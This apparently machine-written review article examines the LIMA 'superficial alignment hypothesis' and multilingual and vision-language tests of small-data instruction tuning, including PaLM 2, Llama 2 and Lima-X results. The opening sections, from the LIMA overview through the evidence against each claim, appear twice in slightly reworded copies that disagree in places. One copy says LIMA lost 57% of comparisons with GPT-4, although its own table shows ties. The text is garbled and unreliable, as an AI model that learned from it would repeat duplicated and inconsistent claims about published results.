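# Small-Data Instruction Tuning Beyond English Text: Multilingual and Vision-Language Tests of the LIMA Hypothesis

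## What LIMA claimed and what a test beyond English text must show

Instruction tuning further trains a language model on pairs of instructions and good responses so that it answers questions and carries out requests instead of merely continuing text. In 2023, researchers at Meta AI and three universities reported that about 1,000 carefully chosen English pairs could be enough. They proposed that this works because the model has already learned nearly everything it needs, and tuning mostly teaches it how to present an answer. Others have since tried small tuning sets in other languages and on models that take images as input. Those trials provide evidence about how many examples a model needs and whether the proposed explanation is right, but answering one question does not settle the other.

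### Pretraining, tuning and LIMA

Developers first pretrain a large language model on an enormous body of text, adjusting its weights (internal numbers) so that it predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. The resulting base model has learned grammar, facts and some skill at tasks such as translation, because these help with prediction, but it is awkward to use. If a user requests a soup recipe, it may produce a reader's comment on one, because such comments are common on the web. Instruction tuning applies the same kind of training to a much smaller, carefully selected set of prompts with good replies. Commercial developers usually add reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the model for responses that people prefer.

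In *LIMA* ("Less Is More for Alignment"), Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) left out reinforcement learning and cut the tuning set to 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens. They took 400 questions and answers from the Stack Exchange forums, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit and 50 examples from a research collection of language tasks. They wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted the prompts to vary widely and the responses to sound as if one helpful assistant had written them all. For instance, they kept only well-rated Stack Exchange answers of 1,200 to 4,096 characters and threw out any written in the first person.

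LIMA used this set to tune LLaMa, a Meta base model with 65 billion parameters. It then tested the tuned model against five competitors on 300 new prompts, asking crowd workers whether the tuned model's response or a competitor's was better. It repeated the comparison with GPT-4 as the judge.

| LIMA against | Crowd workers: LIMA better / tie / worse (%) | GPT-4: LIMA better / tie / worse (%) |
|---|---|---|
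| GPT-4 | 18 / 25 / 57 | 19 / 15 / 66 |
| Claude | 24 / 22 / 54 | 14 / 23 / 63 |
| Bard | 33 / 25 / 42 | 27 / 26 / 47 |
| DaVinci003 | 44 / 21 / 35 | 54 / 23 / 23 |
| Alpaca 65B | 53 / 21 / 26 | 64 / 19 / 17 |

The paper's best-known result is that LIMA matched or beat GPT-4 in 43% of cases. That figure includes ties, and LIMA lost most of its comparisons with GPT-4. The comparison with Alpaca 65B is more informative because Alpaca is the same LLaMa model tuned on 52,000 examples. But Alpaca's examples were generated automatically, so the two training sets differ in quality as well as size.

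To separate these factors, Zhou and colleagues tuned a smaller, 7-billion-parameter LLaMa on several sets and had ChatGPT grade the responses for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the grade by half a point. Tuning on varied Stack Exchange prompts produced higher grades than tuning on wikiHow prompts, which all ask how to do something. Enlarging the filtered set as much as 16-fold did not raise the grade.

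### Two claims in one hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues offer the superficial alignment hypothesis as an explanation. It holds that a model learns its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. They infer that if tuning is largely about style, a rather small set of examples should be enough.

The *data-efficiency claim* is that a small, well-chosen tuning set works as well as a large one. The *style-only claim* is that tuning changes how a model responds but not what it knows or can do. If the style-only claim is true, the data-efficiency claim is likely to be true as well, on the reasonable assumption that a model can learn a style from few examples. A thousand answers written in the same style give a model plenty of evidence about that style, even though they contain very little information about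 a subject such as chemistry.

The reverse inference does not hold. A small set that works well may have taught only a manner of answering, or it may have made routine an ability that the base model had but seldom used. LIMA reports a case of the second kind. The 1,000 examples included no conversations, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in live chats. After the team added 30 dialogues and tuned again, the model failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Keeping track of a conversation seems to be more than a matter of style. Zhou and colleagues describe the change as invoking a capability learned in pretraining, which fits the pretraining part of their hypothesis better than the part about formats.

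*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) discusses a model that matched OpenAI's o1-preview at mathematical and logical reasoning after tuning on only 1,000 samples. The paper attributes the gain to an ability already present in the pretrained weights, as LIMA would, but the gain itself is not stylistic.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, separate two effects of training according to what the base model can already produce within a realistic number of attempts. They call it elicitation when training makes common a behaviour that the base model produces only rarely in those attempts, and creation when training brings new behaviours within reach. Elicitation alone can raise a benchmark score sharply, so interpreting a higher score after tuning requires knowing what the base model could already do with repeated sampling.

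### What would count against each claim

The data-efficiency claim would be weakened if scores kept rising as the tuning set grew while the quality and variety of the examples stayed the same. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found roughly this in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They tuned models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples and tested them on mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. Scores followed a power law in the number of examples, so each further gain took more data, but scores were still rising past 1,000 examples. Much of the disagreement with LIMA is probably because its flat curve came from helpfulness grades, whereas these tests mostly have right and wrong answers.

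Evidence against the style-only claim has to show that a tuned model gets more answers right for some reason other than tidier formatting. Raghavendra and colleagues looked for this by having GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the tuning set grew. I find this fairly strong evidence against a literal reading of "style only", though it leaves open whether the extra examples taught reasoning or drew out more of the ability the model already had.

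## What LIMA claimed and what a test beyond English text must show

Instruction tuning is the further training of a language model on pairs of instructions and good responses. It turns a model that only continues text into one that answers questions and carries out requests. In 2023, researchers at Meta AI and three universities reported that 1,000 carefully chosen English pairs could be enough for this. They suggested that this works because the model has already learned nearly everything it needs, and tuning mostly teaches it how to present an answer. Others have since tried small tuning sets in other languages and on models that take images as input. Those trials bear on how many examples a model needs and on whether the proposed explanation is right, but answering one question does not settle the other.

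### Pretraining, tuning and LIMA

A large language model starts with pretraining. Developers train a neural network on an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal numbers, or weights, so that it predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. The resulting base model has learned grammar, facts and some skill at tasks such as translation, since all of these help with prediction, but it is awkward to use. If asked for a soup recipe, it may produce a reader's comment on a soup recipe, because such comments are common on the web. Instruction tuning applies the same kind of training to a much smaller and more carefully selected body of text, in which every prompt has a good reply. Commercial developers usually add reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the model for responses that people prefer.

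In *LIMA* ("Less Is More for Alignment"), Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) left out reinforcement learning and cut the tuning set to exactly 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens. They took 400 questions and answers from the Stack Exchange forums, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit and 50 examples from a research collection of language tasks. They wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted the prompts to vary widely and the responses to sound alike, as if one helpful assistant had written them all. For example, they kept only well-rated Stack Exchange answers of 1,200 to 4,096 characters and threw out any written in the first person.

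They used this set to tune LLaMa, a Meta base model with 65 billion parameters. They then gave the tuned model and five competitors 300 new prompts and asked crowd workers which of two responses was better. They repeated the comparison with GPT-4 as the judge.

| LIMA against | Crowd workers: LIMA better / tie / worse (%) | GPT-4: LIMA better / tie / worse (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18 / 25 / 57 | 19 / 15 / 66 |
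| Claude | 24 / 22 / 54 | 14 / 23 / 63 |
| Bard | 33 / 25 / 42 | 27 / 26 / 47 |
| DaVinci003 | 44 / 21 / 35 | 54 / 23 / 23 |
| Alpaca 65B | 53 / 21 / 26 | 64 / 19 / 17 |

The paper's headline result is that LIMA matched or beat GPT-4 in 43% of cases, which means it lost the other 57%. The comparison with Alpaca 65B is more informative, because Alpaca is the same LLaMa model tuned on 52,000 examples. Even so, Alpaca's examples were generated automatically, so the two training sets differ in quality as well as size.

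To separate the effects of these factors, Zhou and colleagues tuned a smaller LLaMa, with 7 billion parameters, on several training sets and had ChatGPT grade the responses for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the grade by half a point. Training on varied Stack Exchange prompts led to higher grades than training on wikiHow prompts, which all ask how to do something. Increasing the size of the filtered set as much as 16-fold did not improve the grade.

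### Two claims in one hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues explain their result with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. They infer that if tuning is largely about style, a rather small set of examples should suffice.

The *data-efficiency claim* is that a small, well-chosen tuning set does as well as a large one. The *style-only claim* is that tuning changes how a model responds and not what it knows or can do. If the style-only claim is true, the data-efficiency claim is likely, provided that style can be learned from few examples. That is a fair assumption, because a thousand answers in one style contain plenty of evidence about that style, even if they contain very little about a subject such as chemistry.

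The reverse inference does not hold, because a small set that works well may have taught only a manner of answering, or it may have made routine an ability that the base model already had but seldom used. LIMA contains a case of the second kind. The 1,000 examples included no conversations, and in live chats the model failed on 15 of 42 turns. After the team added 30 dialogues and tuned again, it failed on 1 of 46, and excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Keeping track of a conversation seems more than a matter of style. Zhou and colleagues describe the change as calling up a capability from pretraining, which fits what they say about pretraining better than what they say about formats.

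*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) discusses a model that matched OpenAI's o1-preview at reasoning after tuning on only 1,000 samples. The paper's explanation is the same as LIMA's, that the ability was already present in the pretrained weights, but few people would call the gain stylistic.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, start from what a base model can produce in a realistic number of attempts. Some behaviours appear in almost every attempt, while others are rare but appear at least once in many attempts. Training that makes these rare behaviours common can raise a benchmark score sharply without adding anything new. Li and Liu call this elicitation, and reserve "creation" for training that brings new behaviours within reach. A higher score after tuning could come from either, so distinguishing them requires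 knowing what the base model could already do with repeated sampling.

### What would count against each claim

The data-efficiency claim would be weakened if scores kept rising as the tuning set grew while the quality and variety of the examples stayed the same. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found roughly this in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They tuned models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples and tested them on mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. Scores followed a power law in the number of examples, so each further gain took more data, but scores kept rising past 1,000 examples. Much of the disagreement with LIMA is probably due to the measures used, since LIMA's flat curve came from helpfulness grades, whereas these benchmarks have checkable answers.

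Evidence against the style-only claim must show that a tuned model gets more answers right for some reason other than tidier formatting. Raghavendra and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Improvements in formatting levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the tuning set grew. This is fairly strong evidence against a literal reading of "style only", though it leaves open whether the extra examples taught reasoning or drew out more of the ability the model already had.

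The same team also showed how easily a preference test can hide the difference. They tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 maths problems. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the maths copy 46.5%. GPT-4o, asked which response was better, nonetheless chose the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time. (On the multi-step questions it sided with the more accurate model.)

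Some results fall between the two possibilities. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal states of six base models and their tuned versions to see what information those states held, then compared this with the models' answers. For German texts, the states separated human from AI writing well, but the answers did not, and tuning made the answers worse on average. For true and false statements containing negations, tuning corrected answers that several base models had got wrong. In both cases, the models held the information before and after tuning, but tuning changed how they used it and so how many answers were right. Because a model can hold information without using it to answer correctly, a careful test should say whether it measures the information a model holds or what the model can do with it.

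### The hypothesis as program length

Much of the dispute turns on words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities", which the hypothesis leaves vague. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a length. For them a task T consists of inputs, with a probability for each, and a rule for scoring outputs. Its complexity at a target score δ is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches δ on average. They then let the program use the weights θ of a pretrained model for free:

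C(T at δ, given θ) = the smallest len(P) among programs P that score at least δ with access to θ

The hypothesis is now that many useful tasks need only a short program when a pretrained model is available, but would need a very long one from scratch. The definition sets no cut-off for "short". Instead, the team plots the best score they can reach at each program length.

Nobody can compute the shortest program, so researchers build candidate programs and count their length in bits. Some programs put a few examples in the prompt, some tune the model on a small set, and some include extra weights. The count covers the Python script and the compressed examples or weights, but not standard software libraries. Each count is an upper bound, since a shorter program may exist.

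Their English-to-French example measures translation quality with BLEU, which counts the words and short word sequences (usually up to four words) that a machine translation shares with a human reference, deducts points for translations that are too short, and runs from 0 to 100. OLMo3-7B, an open base model with 7 billion parameters, scores 22.63 with no adaptation and 34.43 with a program of 3,992 bits, or 499 bytes. Most of those bits must be the script, because the scripts for the prompting and small-set methods take up 2,832 to 3,704 bits alone. That leaves at most about 1,200 bits for information about French.

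The model cannot have learned French from so little information. The result is good evidence for the data-efficiency claim in a widely used language, and for the view that the ability came from pretraining. It is weaker evidence about style, because a model that translates a sentence correctly and then adds unnecessary text loses BLEU points for the extra words. The gain may therefore come partly from cleaner formatting and partly from better translation.

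Instruction following appears to take much more information. IFEval tests it with rules that a computer can check, such as using only lower-case letters or avoiding commas. The best scores need programs of slightly over 10^7 bits (about 1.25 megabytes), some 2,500 times the length of the French program. The comparison is not quite fair, since the French figure is for a large gain and the IFEval figure is for the highest score reached. Still, the result fits a little awkwardly with the style-only claim, because the task is so close to pure form.

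This framework also answers part of Raghavendra and colleagues' argument. A model may need little information to reach a high score but far more to gain the last few points. With 4,358 bits, the larger OLMo3-32B gets 72.2% on GSM8K; with a program the size of a single image file it gets 78.4%, and longer programs barely help. The restatement gives up the claim that tuning changes only style, because a short program can switch on a latent ability just as well as it can change a manner of speaking.

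### What changes outside English text

If tuning mostly draws on what a model learned in pretraining, its success in a language should depend on how much of that language the model saw in pretraining. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) reports that about 90% of the documents used to pretrain Llama 2 were in English, compared with about 40% of those in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. The tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B scores 78.8% on a set of school maths problems in English and 53.2% on the same problems in Japanese.

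However, tuning on one language may also improve a model in another, an effect called *cross-lingual transfer*. Shaham and colleagues found that as few as 40 non-English examples in an English tuning set improved a model's responses in other languages. Some of this improvement may be only a change of format, as when a model stops answering Spanish questions in English. If small-data tuning failed in a language that was rare in the pretraining data, the failure would count against the data-efficiency claim for that language but would fit the hypothesis, which predicts that tuning has little to bring out there. It would be stronger evidence against the style-only claim if a small tuning set gave a model facts or skills in a language where repeated sampling of the base model had turned up none.

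Images add a further training step. A vision-language model joins a language model to an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into numerical features. *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual design, in which a small connecting network, the projector, converts those features into a form the language model can process alongside words. Developers first train only the projector, typically on many captioned pictures. They then tune the projector and the language model together on instructions about images. InstructionGPT-4, since renamed MM-LIMA, used only 200 selected examples for tuning, but that count excludes the data used in the first stage.

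*Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that the projector stage reaches its full benefit with a small share of the usual data, and interprets this as a sign that the stage only roughly matches pictures to words. If so, the later tuning may have to teach some of the finer connections. A text-only model doesn't need to learn these connections, so the claim that tuning teaches only style is less plausible from the outset for models that handle images.

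Many of these experiments rely on a *model judge*, a language model that scores responses or picks the better of two, as GPT-4 did for LIMA. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that these judges can favour a response because of its position, its length or the fact that the judge itself generated it. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) found that verdicts were often inconsistent across 25 languages. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) found that many judges scoring answers about images barely lowered their scores when a black square replaced the picture.

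## How few non-English examples are needed: the PaLM 2 and Llama 2 experiments

LIMA used English examples and tests. Two teams, working at about the same time, asked how much of a tuning set must be in other languages for a model to follow instructions in those languages. Researchers at Google and Tel Aviv University used PaLM 2, which Google had pretrained on hundreds of languages. A team based in Zurich used Llama 2 and other models whose pretraining text was mostly English. Both found that a little non-English data helps a lot. The gains probably differ in kind, though, because PaLM 2 already answered in the user's language after tuning on any single language, while Llama 2 often did not.

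### Forty examples in a set of 4,640

Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, combined LIMA's 1,000 examples with the first prompt and response from 3,640 OpenAssistant conversations, in which crowdworkers played both user and assistant. They used Google Translate to translate all 4,640 pairs into Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Estonian, Finnish, Hebrew, Hindi, Italian, Russian, Spanish and Swahili. They tuned PaLM 2-S, tested it on 617 other instructions translated in the same way, and used PaLM 2-L, a larger model that was already tuned, as the judge.

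Each score compares two models. For every test language, the team tuned a copy of PaLM 2-S on the full set in that language alone, and this copy served as the baseline. The judge compared the baseline's response with the other model's response twice, with the order reversed the second time. A response won if the judge picked it both times, and the two tied if the judge changed its pick. A win counts 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0:

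score = 100 × (wins + 0.5 × ties) / number of instructions

Suppose a model tuned on English wins 200 of the 617 comparisons in Czech, ties 150 and loses 267. Its score is 100 × (200 + 75) / 617, or about 44.6. A score of 50 would mean the judge found it as good overall as the model tuned on Czech.

The team first tuned 12 copies of the model, each on a different language, and tested them on the other 11. All 12 improved in languages they had not been tuned on. The copy tuned on Hindi had the lowest average but still scored above 30 in 9 of the 11 languages. A model can reach 30 by winning 30% of comparisons and losing the rest, or by tying 60% and winning none. The copy tuned on English had the highest average, and those tuned on Italian and Spanish also did consistently well.

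Next they replaced part of the English set with the same examples in other languages, keeping its size and content constant. The smallest replacement, 1% of the set, substantially raised the non-English scores with only 40 examples across 11 languages, an average of fewer than four per language. Larger replacements gradually lowered the English score. When the team divided the set equally among all 12 languages, the model matched or beat the baseline in 8 of them, although each baseline had 12 times as many examples in its own language.

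More surprisingly, the improvement extended to languages absent from the tuning set. In a second round of swaps, replacing 1% of the English examples with Arabic, Finnish, Italian, Russian and Swahili ones improved responses in Czech, Estonian, Hebrew, Hindi, Spanish and Chinese. A few Finnish and Swahili examples cannot teach a model Hebrew, so the tuning must have changed how PaLM 2 used the Hebrew it had already learned, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts.

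For a fixed total number of examples, the average score on unseen languages rose with each tuning language added, almost reaching 50 at four. Adding more languages did not seem to help. It was less clear which languages transfer best. Among seven Slavic languages, neither a shared script nor mutual intelligibility predicted transfer. Croatian and Czech, for example, transferred to Russian better than Serbian did, even though, of the three, only Serbian shares the Cyrillic alphabet with Russian.

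### How much the PaLM 2 scores can show

The 40 non-English examples were part of a training set more than four times the size of LIMA's, and nearly all the rest was English instruction data. Training ran for 2,000 steps of 128 examples each, or about 55 passes over the set, so the model may have trained on each non-English example dozens of times. The exact number is uncertain because the team kept the saved version that did best on 250 held-out examples, which may have come from early in the run. The experiment supports a fairly narrow form of the data-efficiency claim, that a model given thousands of examples in English needs very few in other languages. It does not show that 40 examples, or even 1,000, would be enough on their own.

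Equal scores in two languages also don't show that a model is equally good in both, because each score is relative to a baseline in that language. A model that scores 50 in both Spanish and Swahili matches the baseline in each language, but the Swahili baseline may be much worse. Native speakers graded 50 baseline responses in each of English, Spanish, Russian and Hebrew, and rated them about as highly as LIMA's English responses or higher. The other eight languages had no such check.

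Relative scoring also affects another of the paper's findings. Shaham and colleagues compared the amount of each language in PaLM 2's pretraining data with how well tuning on that language transferred to others, and found a correlation of only 0.22 when English was excluded. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis that a model's abilities come almost entirely from pretraining, because that hypothesis makes its clearest prediction about the test language rather than the tuning language. Relative scores could easily miss an effect of the test language, since a model with little Swahili in its pretraining data would produce both a weak baseline and a weak competitor. With only about a dozen languages to compare, a correlation of 0.22 is also compatible with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one.

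The judge and the tested models both belong to the PaLM 2 family. Any bias towards the judge's own kind of text should roughly cancel out, because both responses came from copies of PaLM 2-S. Weaknesses shared across the family are a bigger problem. If PaLM 2 models write clumsy Estonian, for example, a PaLM 2 judge may not mark them down for it. To check the judge, the team had two native speakers in each of four languages compare 50 pairs of responses. Identical verdicts counted as full agreement, and a tie against a preference counted as half.

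| Language | Agreement between two humans (%) | Agreement between judge and humans (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 79.0 | 76.5 | 2.5 |
| Spanish | 80.0 | 77.0 | 3.0 |
| English | 85.0 | 79.5 | 5.5 |
| Hebrew | 82.0 | 75.0 | 7.0 |

The judge agrees with human raters nearly as often as a second person does in Spanish and Russian, but less often in Hebrew. For comparison, two raters who picked at random and never declared a tie would agree about 50% of the time. There are again no figures for the languages where we would most expect the judge to do poorly.

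The paper acknowledges two remaining limits: it tests a single base model, and all of its non-English data come from machine translation. Translation keeps the content the same in every language, but it also means the models were trained and tested on the same kind of translated prose. People writing in Hindi or Finnish may phrase their requests differently and ask about different things.

### Two or three languages for English-centred models

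Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023), in *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, ran a similar experiment on models with much less exposure to other languages. In Llama 2's pretraining data, German was the most common identified language after English, yet it made up only 0.17% of the documents, and Slovenian made up 0.01%. They started with 3,200 English conversations from OpenAssistant and replaced 200 of them at a time with conversations in another language, adding Spanish, Russian, German, Chinese and French in that order. Even the set with all six languages was more than two-thirds English.

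They worked mainly with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and tested it on five tasks. For dialogue, GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the helpfulness of answers to 300 translated prompts on a scale from 1 to 6. For sentence simplification, the model rewrote difficult sentences in plainer words, and they scored the results against human versions using SARI, a standard measure. The other three tasks were finding the answer to a question in a passage (XQuAD), answering multiple-choice common-sense questions (X-CSQA), and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (XNLI).

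| Task | Does answering in the wrong language cost points? | Effect of adding tuning languages, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Yes, the grade becomes 1 | Large gain from the second language, flat after the third |
| Simplification | Yes, in proportion to how often it happens | Much the same, when the whole prompt is in the test language |
| XQuAD | Usually, since the answer must match the passage | Slight gain in languages such as German and Chinese |
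| X-CSQA | No, the answer is a letter | No consistent gain |
| XNLI | No, the model only ranks three given texts | No gain |

In dialogue, performance improved about as much in languages outside the tuning set as in those it included. Two further tests suggest that the variety of languages was responsible. Replacing the non-English conversations with translations of the English ones made no significant difference, so the gain did not come from more varied requests. When the team fixed the number of non-English examples at 400, spreading them over more languages kept improving the results. Adding examples in the same languages helped less.

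The improvement did not reach Greek, Hindi and Icelandic, which were so rare in Llama 2's pretraining data that Meta did not report their shares. Responses in these languages looked convincing at first, and software could identify the language, but on closer reading they were mostly nonsense. Kew and colleagues take this to mean that pretraining limits transfer. That is a natural reading, but all five languages they added were relatively well represented in pretraining, so the experiment shows that tuning on Spanish or Russian does not carry over to Hindi, not what a few hundred Hindi examples would do.

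Results from other models support this interpretation. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, dialogue in the better-represented languages often matched English, and two tuning languages were usually enough where the smaller model had needed three. Greek, Hindi and Icelandic improved but stayed poor. Llama 3 8B has about a ninth as many parameters as Llama 2 70B, but Meta pretrained it on 15 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion. It performed about as well as Llama 2 70B in most languages and better in Greek and Hindi. Falcon 7B, whose pretraining data seem to have included even fewer languages than Llama 2's, improved only in some major European languages and Chinese. The number of tuning languages needed therefore hardly changed between models, but how well the tuned models performed, and in which languages, varied greatly.

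### Learning which language to answer in

The middle column of the table suggests that much of the gain came from models replying in the right language more often. Kew and colleagues gave any dialogue response in the wrong language the lowest grade, 1, because GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes overlooked the mismatch. If a model's answers deserve a 4 on average but it replies to half of all German prompts in English, its average grade is 2.5. Tuning it to reply in German every time would raise the average to 4, even if no answer became more helpful. The team also multiplied simplification scores by the share of responses in the right language, which has a similar effect. There was no reliable gain on the two tasks where the language of the response could not matter.

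*Response-language agreement* means that a model answers in the language of the prompt. English-only tuning can damage it badly. In *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) measured how often every line of a response was in the user's language. Across Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese, the rate was 98.5% for the base version of Llama 2 70B and only 6.0% for Meta's instruction-tuned version. The base model was not necessarily more useful, but it could clearly write in these languages, and tuning had made it prone to switching to English.

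A controlled comparison in the same paper shows how little it takes to correct this. The base version of Cohere's Command R responded in the user's language 86.2% of the time. Tuning on English alone lowered this to 77.8%, while tuning on a mixture that was 90% English raised it to 98.3%. Putting five worked examples in the prompt, without any tuning, raised it to 99.0%, even though none of the examples was in the language of the test. Since five examples were enough to bring out this ability, the base model surely had it already.

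Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*. They argue that giving wrong-language answers the lowest score mixes language with quality, so they graded language on its own, from 0 to 2, and graded everything else only on responses in the right language. They tuned one Llama 2 13B model on about 15,000 English examples and another on the same examples plus machine translations into French, Portuguese and Russian. In those three languages, the translations raised the language grade given by human raters from 1.87 to 1.96, but helpfulness fell from 1.35 to 1.09 and factual accuracy from 1.46 to 1.24. Poor translations may explain some of the drop, and the raters saw only 30 prompts per language. Even so, the only clear benefit of the multilingual data was that the model answered in the right language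 more often.

The same experiments cast doubt on a stronger claim by Kew and colleagues, that tuning on two or three languages is "necessary" as well as sufficient. With 15,000 English examples and a well-chosen learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), Llama 2 usually answered in the right language without any non-English tuning data. With LIMA's 1,000 English examples it often did not, and its language grade was only 1.27. Cutting the larger set to a similar size gave similar results, so LIMA's content was not the cause. However, every run used the same number of training steps, so the model went over the small sets more often, and that repetition may have caused some of the damage. Still, 1,000 English examples that work well in English can make a model worse for people who use other languages, and adding a few examples in other languages is an easy remedy.

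Correcting responses written in the wrong language cannot explain the improvement in PaLM 2. Shaham and colleagues checked 240 responses from models that had each been tuned on one language and tested on another, and 239 were in the language of the prompt. They suggest that this is due to PaLM 2's multilingual pretraining. Since there was almost no language error left to correct, the 40 examples must have improved something else that affected the judge's preferences, possibly fluency, tone, length or substance. We cannot tell which from a preference score, so the result is good evidence that few non-English examples are enough, but little help in deciding whether tuning changes only style.

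The Llama 2 evidence fits the style-only claim better. Kew and colleagues present their findings as a refinement of LIMA's hypothesis. In their view, a small amount of multilingual data teaches the model a simple rule, to match its output language to the prompt's, and this guides it towards "language-specific subdistributions" of what it learned in pretraining. Output language is almost purely a matter of format, and the reasoning tests showed no reliable change. The reasoning result deserves limited weight, however, because the tuning data were ordinary conversations. Raghavendra and colleagues found large gains in mathematics after tuning on mathematics problems, and neither multilingual experiment tried anything comparable.

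The 40-example result is Shaham's and the two-to-three-language result is Kew's, but *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) reverses the attributions. That paper's experiments show that a recipe for instruction tuning may not carry over to reinforcement learning. Training a small Llama 3.2 model on Ukrainian maths problems, with rewards for correct answers, raised accuracy from 53.8% to 70.9%. But the share of Ukrainian words in the model's written reasoning fell from 82.9% to 0.3%, as nearly all of it switched to English. Adding Korean problems did not prevent the switch. A mixture of four languages brought the Ukrainian share back to 79.6% but lowered accuracy to 63.5%.

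## Multilingual results that limit or dispute the hypothesis

The PaLM 2 and Llama 2 experiments mostly supported LIMA, at least on how little non-English data a model needs. Both used base models that had finished pretraining and already wrote their main languages fluently. Weber, Thellmann and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multilingual Instruction-Tuning*, tried LIMA's method on a weaker model and concluded that the superficial alignment hypothesis "does not hold in general".

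### A European model as a counterexample

Weber and colleagues compared two tuning datasets in English, German, French, Italian and Spanish. They created the first, Lima-X, by translating LIMA's examples with DeepL, which gave them 1,030 examples per language (the original 1,000 plus the 30 dialogues). The translations have flaws, such as some translated variable names in code and poorly translated jokes and poems. The second, Bactrian-X, is an existing collection of machine-translated instructions with responses written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. It supplied about 64,000 training examples per language. Its responses average 90 words, compared with 419 in LIMA.

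The team's main base model has 7 billion parameters and comes from a project covering the 24 official languages of the European Union. They used a version saved partway through pretraining, after 1 trillion tokens. English made up 44% of those tokens, and each of the other four languages made up between 4.6% and 8.7%. They also tuned Mixtral-8x7B, a larger and stronger model. To test the tuned models, they built MT-Bench-X, a set of 80 two-turn requests in each language, ranging from writing and role play to mathematics and coding. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 10.

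The 7B model scored about 1 out of 10 before tuning. Lima-X raised its average to between 1.6 and 2.0, depending on the test language, and Bactrian-X raised it to between 3.3 and 3.5. The tuned scores are averages over nine versions of each dataset, some in one language and some mixed. The LIMA recipe failed here, since even the highest Lima-X average is too low for a good assistant.

It is less clear that the number of examples was the cause. When Weber and colleagues cut Bactrian-X down to the size of Lima-X, it still generally produced better models than Lima-X did. A weak model may find a chat model's short answers easier to imitate than long, translated forum posts, or GPT-4 may prefer the chat model's answers. The full Bactrian-X did better than the reduced version, so quantity seems to matter too. But the main comparison, 64,000 examples against 1,030, mixes the effect of quantity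 with the effect of the type of data.

The measurements are also rough. The team scored each model only once because GPT-4 is expensive to run, and some results are hard to believe. The model tuned on Lima-X in four languages without English averaged 2.2 across the five test languages, while the model tuned on the same examples plus the English ones averaged 1.7. Differences of half a point may therefore be noise. The gap between the two data sources is larger than that. In English, the worst Bactrian-X model scored 3.2 and the best Lima-X model scored 2.3.

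GPT-4's reliability as a judge is a further concern. In a German test, it agreed with human raters 39% of the time on the first turn, while the humans agreed with each other 56% of the time. The test probably understates GPT-4's reliability in the main comparison, because the raters were choosing between two Bactrian-X models of similar quality and had four options, including a tie and "both bad".

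The scores by category are more informative about the hypothesis. In English, the average for humanities questions rose from 1.0 before tuning to 1.7 with Lima-X and 5.2 with Bactrian-X. The mathematics average rose from 1.0 to only 1.1 with Lima-X and 1.3 with Bactrian-X, despite Bactrian-X's tens of thousands of extra examples. Weber and colleagues suspect that the model had not learned the necessary skills in pretraining. If they are right, the mathematics result supports LIMA's view that abilities come mainly from pretraining, although Bactrian-X was not designed to teach mathematics.

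Mixtral did well on both small sets, which led the team to suggest that the hypothesis holds better for more capable models. That seems plausible, but tuning Mixtral on the full Bactrian-X would have cost too much, so nobody knows how much it would have gained. Parameter count alone is unlikely to explain the pattern, since LIMA's own flat curve came from a 7B model. I read the European model's results as a counterexample to the data-efficiency claim for weakly pretrained models, but as little evidence for or against the style-only claim.

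### Three examples in the prompt

If tuning only teaches a style, much the same effect should be possible without changing the model's weights. *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (Ponce and Etchegoyhen, 2025) tested this in English, Spanish, French and Basque with URIAL, a method that puts a general instruction and three fixed sample exchanges before every request to a base model. One of these exchanges shows how to handle an unsafe request.

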